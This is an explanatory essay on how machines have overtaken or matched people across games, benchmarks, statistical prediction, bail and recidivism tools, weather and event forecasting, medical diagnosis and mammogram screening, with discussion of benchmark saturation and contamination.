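Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the July 2026 Olympiad, as HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) reports. Seven of the 666 contestants also had perfect scores, according to the same article. An investor claimed perfect scores for four more models. The Olympiad's organisers graded the two companies' entries, but AI agents graded the investor's four, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). No system can outscore the best contestants, because they already have full marks.

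People solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 62% of individual attempts, while AI systems scored under 5% when the puzzles were released in 2025. Margondai and colleagues report that the best verified commercial systems were still far below the human baseline at the end of that year. Newer models may well have closed the gap, given their results on the next set in the series.

That next set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games whose rules the player has to work out. AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other harness preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request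 to the next and condenses long histories. Astra also needed fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

| Task | Human figure | Machine results | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner to best player | Beginner about 1956, superhuman 1994 | About 38 years |
| Chess | Elo 800 (beginner) to 2882 (highest) | 800 in 1957, 2902 in 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to top-ranked player | Above beginner by 1987, superhuman 2017 | Over 30 years |
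| Limit poker | Above-average player to superhuman | 1997, 2015 | 18 years |
| StarCraft | New player to strong professional | 1998, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 82% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 88.4% and 83.5% in 1996, 97.5% and 93.4% in 2016 | 20 years by the dates, "about ten" in the source |
| ImageNet | 19% error untrained, 5.1% trained | 15.3% in 2012, 4.5% in 2015 | 3 years |
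| GPQA | Experts 65%, or 74% adjusted | 39% in late 2023, 87.7% in December 2024 | About 1 year |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold threshold 35 of 42 (2025), best contestants 42 | 28 in 2024, 35 in 2025, 42 in 2026 | 1 year from silver to gold, 2 to full marks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 62% of individual attempts, 100% for the group | Under 5% in 2025 | Not crossed by the end of 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% of games finished by someone | Below 1% in March 2026, 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026 | About 6 months |

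### What produced the crossings

Poker has the most detailed of these histories, and it mostly doesn't show engineers finding particular errors and removing them. All of these histories should show that if correction explains why machines overtake people.

In 2002 researchers at the University of Alberta built PsOpti, a poker program designed to approximate the best possible strategy on the assumption that its opponent did the same. A skilled player, Gautam Rao, beat it by exploiting its inability to adapt to an opponent's habits. The researchers concluded that a program would almost certainly have to model its opponents before it could beat everyone.

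The crossing came with a different method, counterfactual regret minimisation, which the same university used in Polaris, a program it built in 2007. The algorithm repeatedly goes through a simplified version of the game. At each decision it calculates how much better it would have done with each alternative, then chooses the better alternatives more often. Polaris could adapt to opponents only by switching between several prepared strategies, but it beat a team of six professionals. Counting that win as the crossing would put it eight years before the 2015 date in the table.

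In 2015 the university's Cepheus program applied a more efficient version of the method to the entire game and found a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run. The better method and enough computing power made it unnecessary to model opponents, which the researchers had thought they would have to do.

Regret minimisation and neural network training both correct errors, but the algorithm does this millions of times without an engineer diagnosing anything. In ordinary software, engineers find and fix the faults, so a theory that counts faults and repairs is little help in predicting how fast these algorithms should improve.

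Programs passed human performance on ImageNet through this kind of automatic correction, in larger networks. AlexNet's designers concluded that deeper networks could do better but needed more computing power, which improved graphics processors had made available. The network that passed the trained annotator in 2015 had 152 layers. Researchers studied individual errors mostly to understand a system that had already won. They found that people confused similar breeds of dog or forgot that a category existed, while the program failed when a picture needed context. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* attributes only 43% of a 2016 network's errors to the network itself. The rest came from labels that were wrong, too similar to the network's answer or attached to something inconspicuous in the picture. Engineers could remove those errors only by correcting the labels or the scoring rule.

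### Self-play

AlphaGo is a striking example of a machine correcting itself. Early versions learned first from games between strong human players and then improved by playing against themselves. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned entirely from self-play.

The program has a neural network that takes a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search uses these suggestions to explore what might happen over the following moves, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays whole games against itself in this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions better match the moves the search chose and its estimates better match who won. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

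AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, and Grace uses this score to date the crossing. If the older version could beat Ke Jie in at least 11% of games, the new one should beat him at least half the time, and the older version had won its match against him. The score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training without human games and how much from other changes, such as longer training.

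DeepMind then generalised the method as AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AI Impacts estimated AlphaZero's 2017 chess rating at just below 3500, based on a small graph with unclear labels. That is about 600 points above the best human rating on record and close to the 3529 of the top conventional program in 2019. AlphaZero studied no human games, yet it reached roughly the level that chess programmers had needed sixty years to reach.

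The forum post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* counts from the first chess and Go programs that played at a weak human level, decades before AlphaZero. It rejects counting only the hours AlphaZero took to train past the human level. That seems right for a history of the field, since those hours cover only the running of a finished method, on a great many processors at once, and leave out the years researchers spent looking for it. The hours matter more to someone asking what happens when a proven method is applied to a new game.

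Most work doesn't allow self-play of this kind. A Go program can play as many games as its computing power allows, each with a clear winner under the rules, but a program that reads X-rays can't generate new patients with confirmed diagnoses. Even in Go, people later found positions that superhuman programs trained by self-play misjudge.

The recent crossings also owe more to new methods than to repairs. The models that passed the GPQA experts were a new type that reasons at length before answering. At the Olympiad, DeepMind moved in one year from formal proofs to ordinary language. On ARC-AGI-3, part of the gain came from changing the test set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored surprisingly badly at first, and that its score tripled when engineers let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long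 histories. Here engineers did detect an error, find its cause and remove it, but they changed only the software around the model.

### Are crossings getting faster?

The table seems to show crossings speeding up from decades to months. Much of this comes from how the cases got into it.

AI Impacts picked most of its tasks because machines had already overtaken people at them or come close. A task that researchers have worked on since 1980 without success would have a passage of more than 45 years, but it is left out because it has no end date. This problem also biases the durations for recent benchmarks toward short ones. GPQA appeared in late 2023, so any crossing of it by late 2026 had to take three years or less. Benchmarks of the same age that will take twenty years aren't counted because they haven't been crossed yet.

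The rows also cover different parts of the human range. The chess row runs from a beginner to the best player in history, but the Olympiad row starts at a silver medal, already far beyond most people. A comparable chess row would start at a professional's rating of 2200. At the average pace of 43 points a year, the climb from there to 2882 would have taken about 16 years, which is eight times as long as the Olympiad row's two years instead of twenty-five times.

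A related problem is that timing on a new benchmark starts when the benchmark is released, however long the technology has been in development. Image classifiers existed by 1998, which was 14 years before AlexNet passed the untrained volunteers. Language models had also been in development for years before anyone tested them on GPQA.

Models may also have seen the answers, because benchmark questions, or close copies of them, can end up in their training data, a problem known as contamination. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in public software projects. Given only a bug's description, models identified the faulty file far more often in the benchmark's projects than in others, which suggests they had memorized material from those projects. Leaked solutions and weak checks may have inflated scores on SWE-bench severalfold.

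A benchmark can also stop being informative even if machines never pass the human score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 widely used text benchmarks, so its sample wasn't limited to those that machines had passed. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models can't be reliably told apart and are close to the highest score anyone expects. By its index, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. The definition leaves out human baselines because good ones are often missing.

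The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. If *R* is the first gap divided by the standard error of the difference, the index is

e^(−R²)

which is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 88%. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 20, when they calculate the standard error. That gives an *R* of 0.42 and an index of 0.84, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 questions, *R* would be 1.89 and the index 0.03, which counts as low.

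The figure of 29 depends heavily on which question count is used. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the benchmarks' ranking changed little. The index can also be high when the best models are all stuck at the same poor score, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. The result therefore doesn't show that machines have mastered half of all benchmarks, let alone overtaken people on them.

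The evidence on speed is weaker still. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. Only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their test questions private. These saturated about as often as the public ones, but four is too few to show how much contamination matters.

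Short crossings keep occurring because benchmarks saturate. Once a benchmark no longer separates the leading models, developers replace it with a harder one, and the next generation of models starts closing the gap. By November 2026 the top three models on a new robotics test scored 79, 78 and 75, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the organisation was already adding harder tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, saturated at 98%. A score that high leaves the test little more to measure, but it doesn't show how mathematicians would do under the same conditions.

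These objections apply least to the Olympiad results. The problems are new each year, so models can't have memorised them. The contest existed long before the models did, and the 2025 and 2026 systems had far less human help than those of 2024. The results are good evidence that machines went from strong to perfect on this kind of problem in two years, but they don't show how long machines took to get from beginner to silver-medal level.

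The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is partly real. ARC Prize ran the test on games it doesn't publish in full, and 62.7% with its own harness is far above any score from March. But the scoring rule exaggerates the rise because it squares the ratio of human to machine moves. A system that finished every level would score 1% if it needed ten times as many moves as the reference person and 64% if it needed 1.25 times as many, so an eightfold improvement in efficiency would raise its score 64-fold.

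Go programs went from their first win over a professional in 2015 to beating a world champion six months later, in 2016, so fast progress near the top of the human range isn't new. Similar jumps now also happen in science questions, mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, often with the same general-purpose models. None of these cases shows a machine going from beginner to best in a year or two, because each performance record starts well after the research did.

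## Do statistical models predict better than experts?

Formulas for predicting human behaviour did well from the start, whereas machines usually overtook people only after years of work on a method. Researchers began testing these formulas for parole decisions in the 1920s, and the calculations were simple enough to do with a pencil.

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining facts about a person, such as test scores, age and criminal record, to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts and makes a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them mechanically. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which the expert and the formula had the same information, and the experts never predicted better than the formulas.

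A later meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. Meehl, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gave a lower figure, saying that no more than 5% of the 136 studies favoured the clinician. In a large share of the studies, formulas and experts performed about equally well, but a formula that only matches an expert is usually much cheaper.

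The advantage varies by field. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners and finds statistical methods only somewhat more accurate than the practitioners. In medical diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that statistical rules rarely beat doctors' judgement, and that a rule which misses fewer cases generally raises more false alarms.

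### Why a crude rule can win

Suppose that 70 out of every 100 prisoners with a certain record don't reoffend on parole. A rule that predicts that none of them will reoffend is right 70% of the time. An expert tries to do better by picking out 30 they expect to reoffend. If those picks are no better than chance, the expert will be right, on average, about 49 of the 70 people they clear and 9 of the 30 they pick out, or 58% overall. To beat the rule, the expert must be right about more than half of the people they pick out.

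Meehl knew that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. However, experts treat far too many cases as exceptions of this kind.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that this reasoning applies only when there are few possible outcomes, the facts are machine-readable, and we judge the predictions only on average. Someone who cares about one prisoner, or about facts that nobody wrote down, has less reason to prefer the rule.

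Experts also give different answers to the same case, and a formula doesn't. For any one case, the average squared error of a set of judgements is

bias² + noise²

where bias is the gap between the average judgement and the right answer, and noise is the spread of the judgements around their own average. Say a student is going to score 60 in an exam, and three tutors predict 50, 60 and 70. They have no bias, but their average squared error is (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 67. A formula that predicts 65 every time is biased by 5 and has a squared error of 25.

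A formula can predict better than an expert even when it copies the expert's biases, because it leaves out the noise in the expert's judgements. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) describes how researchers fit formulas to experts' own past judgements and found that the formulas often predicted outcomes better than the experts did. Dawes also found that formulas that give every factor equal weight still beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes from numerical information. People still have to choose the factors and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, which they seem to do much better than adding the factors up.

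None of these rules needed to have its mistakes corrected in order to predict better than experts. But consistency makes a rule easier to correct, because the rule repeats the same mistake in every similar case, and enough repetitions will show up in the records.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

Judges in the United States decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases to predict how defendants would behave if released, mainly whether they would miss court. The model used the charge, the defendant's age and the criminal record.

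Comparing the model with the judges is hard because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, which is called the selective labels problem. Suppose judges jail defendants who behave alarmingly at the hearing, and the model has no record of that behavior. The released defendants are then safer than jailed defendants with identical records, so a model trained on the released defendants will underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed ones.

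Kleinberg and colleagues worked around part of the problem by using the fact that cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. Of the lenient judge's 90, the model would jail the 10 with the highest predicted risk. The lenient judge released the remaining 80, so their outcomes are on record. If 12 of them fail to appear, compared with 16 of the strict judge's 80, the model's choices were better than the strict judge's.

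This tests only the model's choice of additional people to jail. To estimate the effect of also releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers filled in the missing outcomes using those of released defendants with similar records. They then checked how much riskier the jailed defendants would have to be than the released ones for the gains to disappear. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population fell by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Violent crime also fell, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

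These results come from a simulation, and judges who saw the model's advice might not have followed it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. The overrides made 90% of the judges less accurate than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm, so some judges apparently can recognise exceptional cases that it misses.

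### COMPAS and the online volunteers

COMPAS is commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It had assessed over a million people by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. COMPAS has 137 inputs, but Dressel and Farid nearly matched its accuracy with a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions.

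This result reflects poorly on COMPAS, but it doesn't show how judges would compare. The study also gave the volunteers two kinds of help that judges rarely get. Each description contained only five facts, all relevant, and the volunteers learned after every answer whether they were right, which a judge may not find out for years, if ever.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these conditions. On the original data, with feedback, people were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%, much as before. On the other three sets of data, the algorithms predicted better than people. Feedback helped most in predicting violent crime, for which police rearrested only 11% of the defendants. People were right 60% of the time without feedback and 83% with it, while COMPAS was right 89% of the time.

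But predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence would also have scored 89%. Much of the algorithm's advantage here came from keeping its predictions close to the base rate, the overall share of people who reoffend. The volunteers overestimated the danger even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate.

Ranking people by risk is a fairer test, because predicting the same outcome for everyone gets no credit. Using one data set from a south-western state, Lin and colleagues gave participants 15 facts about each person they rated and no feedback. The half rated riskiest contained 58% of those who later went back to prison, compared with the 50% expected in a random half. The figure was 74% for a standard checklist and 80% for a statistical model that Lin and colleagues fitted themselves. The extra facts had improved the model's results, with hardly any benefit to the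 participants'.

Dressel and Farid's side contested these findings, Scientific American reported. Another reply, *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, concludes that an algorithm beats an individual layperson and equals a group of 20. This is roughly what one would expect, since combining people's answers partly cancels out their individual errors.

*Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* (2022), a review of newer methods, finds that logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, performs about as well as more complex algorithms at predicting reoffending. The median ranking score was 0.74, meaning that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

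### Weather

Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. They also start from the output of physical models, computer programs that calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that these models have improved by about a day per decade, so a five-day forecast is as good as a four-day forecast was ten years earlier. Some of that improvement came from correcting errors, and some from better satellites and faster computers.

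Human weather forecasters used to improve on the models by a useful margin. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) examined about two decades of forecasts from the American Weather Prediction Center. For heavy rain on the following day, the human forecasts were 20% to 40% better than two American models and 5% to 15% better than the European one. The forecasters were good at correcting the models' recurring errors. But they did not beat the best automatic guidance, which combined many model runs and used past records to correct those errors statistically, just as well as people did.

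Learned weather models, which forecast from patterns in decades of past weather, are now in daily use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one beside its physical model in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. The American weather agency followed in December 2025 with a learned model that uses about 0.3% of the computing power of its physical counterpart. It improved forecasts of tropical storms' paths but was worse at forecasting their strength.

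Physical models are still useful, though. The learned models train on reconstructions of past weather that physical models helped to produce, and they generally start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions made in the same way. They also tend to smooth out extremes, because a blurred forecast often has a smaller average error than a sharp one in slightly the wrong place. These studies mostly compare one kind of model with another, so they don't show how much a human forecaster could still add to the learned models.

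### Elections, wars and other world events

Until recently, formulas could not be used to answer most questions about world events, because the relevant information was in news reports and expert commentary, which language models can now read. The hardest people for these models to beat are superforecasters, who are picked for their outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 finding that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

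ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, measures the accuracy of probability forecasts for events that haven't happened yet. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates the others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.04, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

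*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. By July 2026 the gap had more or less closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. The newer models answered different questions, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was, and the comparison becomes less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, which gives it a reason to object, but the criticism is fair. A reader of the October results objected that the comparison was unfair to the models, because it set the median of a human crowd against single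 models, and crowd forecasts are less noisy.

The market questions raise a more serious doubt, because forecasters are given the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did better than copying that price. After allowing for the number of tests, none did, and 442 did worse. The superforecaster median and one AI system, Cassi, came closest. If an AI system matches superforecasters on these questions, that may show little more than that both stayed near the price.

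On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time. AIs also took second and fifth place, and humans took third and fourth. The AIs beat hundreds of people who had chosen to enter a contest with a $5,000 prize, some of them very good forecasters. The contest did not test the AIs against a selected team of professionals under equal conditions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

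FutureEval, the stricter contest, compares AI systems with Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for skill (Metaculus, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best bots scored against a team of Pros. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
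|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The results have changed a lot since mid-2025, but the latest one is still compatible with either side being better, because its reported *p*-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points each way. The best individual forecasters are still human. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The result also depends on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

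Hindustan Times attributes much of the improvement to larger language models, and some of it to start-ups that combine several models or buy data the public models can't access. The start-ups can also restrict a bot to information from before a past event, ask it for a forecast, change its instructions and try again. This lets them correct a bot's errors much faster than people can correct their own, since a person can't forget an outcome and predict it again. But the answers may leak in through the bot's training data or the documents it searches, so *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on past events.

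These are all standard questions about whether something will happen by a certain date, but decision-makers often want to know what would happen *if* they did something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts think the systems still trail the top superforecasters. Human and machine forecasts can also be combined, though this has its own problems.

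### When there is little to predict

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how accurately better methods could predict life outcomes from very rich data. Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld from the teams.

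The Challenge scored entries by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11% (the square root of 0.8 is 0.89), and 0.05 reduces it by about 2.5%. A simple formula with four variables chosen by a specialist did almost as well as the best entries. The Challenge included no human forecasters, so it didn't test whether a social worker who knew the families would have done better.

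Complex models probably gain so little on life outcomes and reoffending because both are hard to predict. If most of the error is irreducible, even a crude rule comes close to the best possible score. Some of the error may still be removable, though. Four thousand families is a small sample for learning the effects of 13,000 variables, and a much larger one might have given the complex models an advantage.

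The speed of feedback mainly affects how well people predict. Feedback raised the accuracy of Lin and colleagues' volunteers from 60% to 83%, whereas COMPAS doesn't learn between cases. Weather forecasters, who get feedback every day, improved on raw model output for decades, while clinicians and judges, who often get none, predict less accurately than rules with two or three factors. In forecasting world events, the Pros recently lost most of their lead because language models improved, not because the Pros' feedback changed.

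Whether AI will now pull far ahead of human forecasters depends on how predictable world events are. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings. Reeves takes this as a sign that forecasters are already near the limit. The post replies that leagues deliberately keep sport unpredictable. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and the market added another 0.4, increasing the total gain by half. The post puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go well beyond the best human forecasters, and predicts that the answer will be known within a year or two.

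## Do diagnostic systems now outperform doctors?

In most studies, statistical rules predict at least as well as clinicians, but someone has to choose the facts that go into the rule. Language models can read the case notes directly, and the best ones now score far above the doctors who tried the same written cases. Written cases differ from ordinary practice, though, because someone has already examined the patient and decided which findings to record, and because journals tend to publish unusual cases.

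### Written cases

Microsoft's MAI-DxO far outscored 21 generalist doctors in 2025 on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned each published case into an interview. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

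A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it specifically. For a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because replying "not available" turned out to hint that the request was off track. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the patient would get largely the right treatment. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies objected to only eight.

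MAI-DxO is one language model playing a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one questions expensive tests and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected that an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests and got the diagnosis wrong, at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795.

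The doctors in the 2025 study couldn't use search engines because the published answers are online. For the version that appeared in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft let the doctors consult reference works and added 325 emergency cases from a database of hospital records. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the new scores.

| Cases | Generalist doctors | MAI-DxO |
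|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 | 19.9%, no reference works | 79.9% to 85.5% |
| Journal cases, 2026 | 36.1%, with reference works | 83.2% |
| Emergency cases, 2026 | 46.8%, with reference works | 80.3% |

The doctors' score on the journal cases nearly doubled, while the system's score hardly changed. Other differences between the two studies may explain part of the rise, but reference books can clearly help. On a set of questions about medicines, primary care doctors scored 48.3% from memory and 61.3% with reference books, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*.

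That still leaves a gap of 47 points on the journal cases, which is too large for the test's rules to explain. The choice of doctors is a better objection. Specialists or teams usually handle cases like these, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that Microsoft compared the system with neither. A family doctor who recognises that a case is beyond them and refers the patient to the right specialist has done the job well, but scores zero on this test.

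Whether MAI-DxO's tests cost less than those ordered by doctors depends on how the system is configured. In 2025 its most accurate version ordered tests worth $7,184 a case, more than twice the doctors' $2,963, while a cheaper version scored 79.9% for about $2,400. Microsoft now estimates that the system's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors'. All of these figures are estimates for simulated patients, and no hospital has yet realized the savings.

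Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying language model. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o scored 49.3% on its own and o3, a later reasoning model, scored 78.6%. In the 2026 study, GPT-5 scored 78.9% with a short basic prompt. According to UA.News, the panel raised that score by about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000 a case, but made no significant difference on the emergency cases. The panel helped weaker models much more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

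None of the journal patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system raises false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and two of them have a brain tumour. A system that spots both tumours but also suspects a tumour in 5% of the other patients would send about 50 people for unnecessary scans. It would still get a perfect score on a test of only sick people. The emergency cases only partly fix the problem, because all of those patients were later admitted to hospital.

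### Records of real patients

Brodeur and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary practice in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science*. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview and two doctors the same records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department at three points: on arrival, at the first contact with a doctor, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors judged all the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model, as NDTV reports.

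On arrival, when the record held little more than vital signs, basic details and a nurse's note, the model was right 67% of the time and the two doctors 50% and 55%. On admission, the model was right 82% of the time and the doctors 70% and 79%, according to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*. In an earlier version of the paper, with 79 patients, the model was right 70% of the time at the stage between arrival and admission, and the doctors 51% and 61%.

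With so few patients, the differences between these percentages represent only a handful of people. When patients arrived, the model diagnosed about nine more of them correctly than the better doctor did. When they were admitted, it diagnosed two more correctly, which could easily be luck.

The result on arrival is also easier to interpret than the one at admission. By admission, a doctor had examined the patient, ordered tests and written up their findings, and the model could read all of it. Part of its 82% may therefore reflect the treating doctors' thinking.

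A text-only comparison holds back the doctors too. The two in the study never saw the patients, so the human baseline shows only how well doctors diagnose from notes. In the emergency department, they could have noticed that someone was grey and sweating, or listened to their chest. Arjun Manrai, one of the senior researchers, similarly told NDTV that real practice involves listening to patients and reading X-rays and heart traces. Both doctors in the study also specialised in internal medicine, whereas an emergency doctor's first concern is often to rule out whatever could kill the patient in the next few hours. The study scored whether they identified the eventual diagnosis, not whether they ruled out those immediate dangers.

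One patient with a blood clot in the lungs was getting worse, and the treating doctors thought the medication had failed. The model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. But nobody could act on the suggestion because the patient had already been through the hospital, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) explains. The study can't show whether the treating doctors would have believed the suggestion, or how many wrong ones they would also have had to investigate.

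The same paper reports some larger gaps on written exercises. The model scored 89% on treatment plans and doctors using conventional resources scored 34%, but that test had only five cases. Brodeur and colleagues also tested the model on 143 journal cases, and it named the right diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80% of the time, according to M3 Global Research. For those cases it could list possible diagnoses, which is easier than committing to one.

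The best models now diagnose from text better than generalists working alone, even when the generalists can consult reference works. It is still unclear whether the models outperform specialists, or generalists who can phone a specialist.

### Reading mammograms

The evidence for image reading is closer to patient care. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In 2021 and 2022, the MASAI trial in Sweden, led by Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening.

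In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the high-risk images, but radiologists decided which women to call back. Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported the cancers found and the workload. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, later reported the interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening.

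| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
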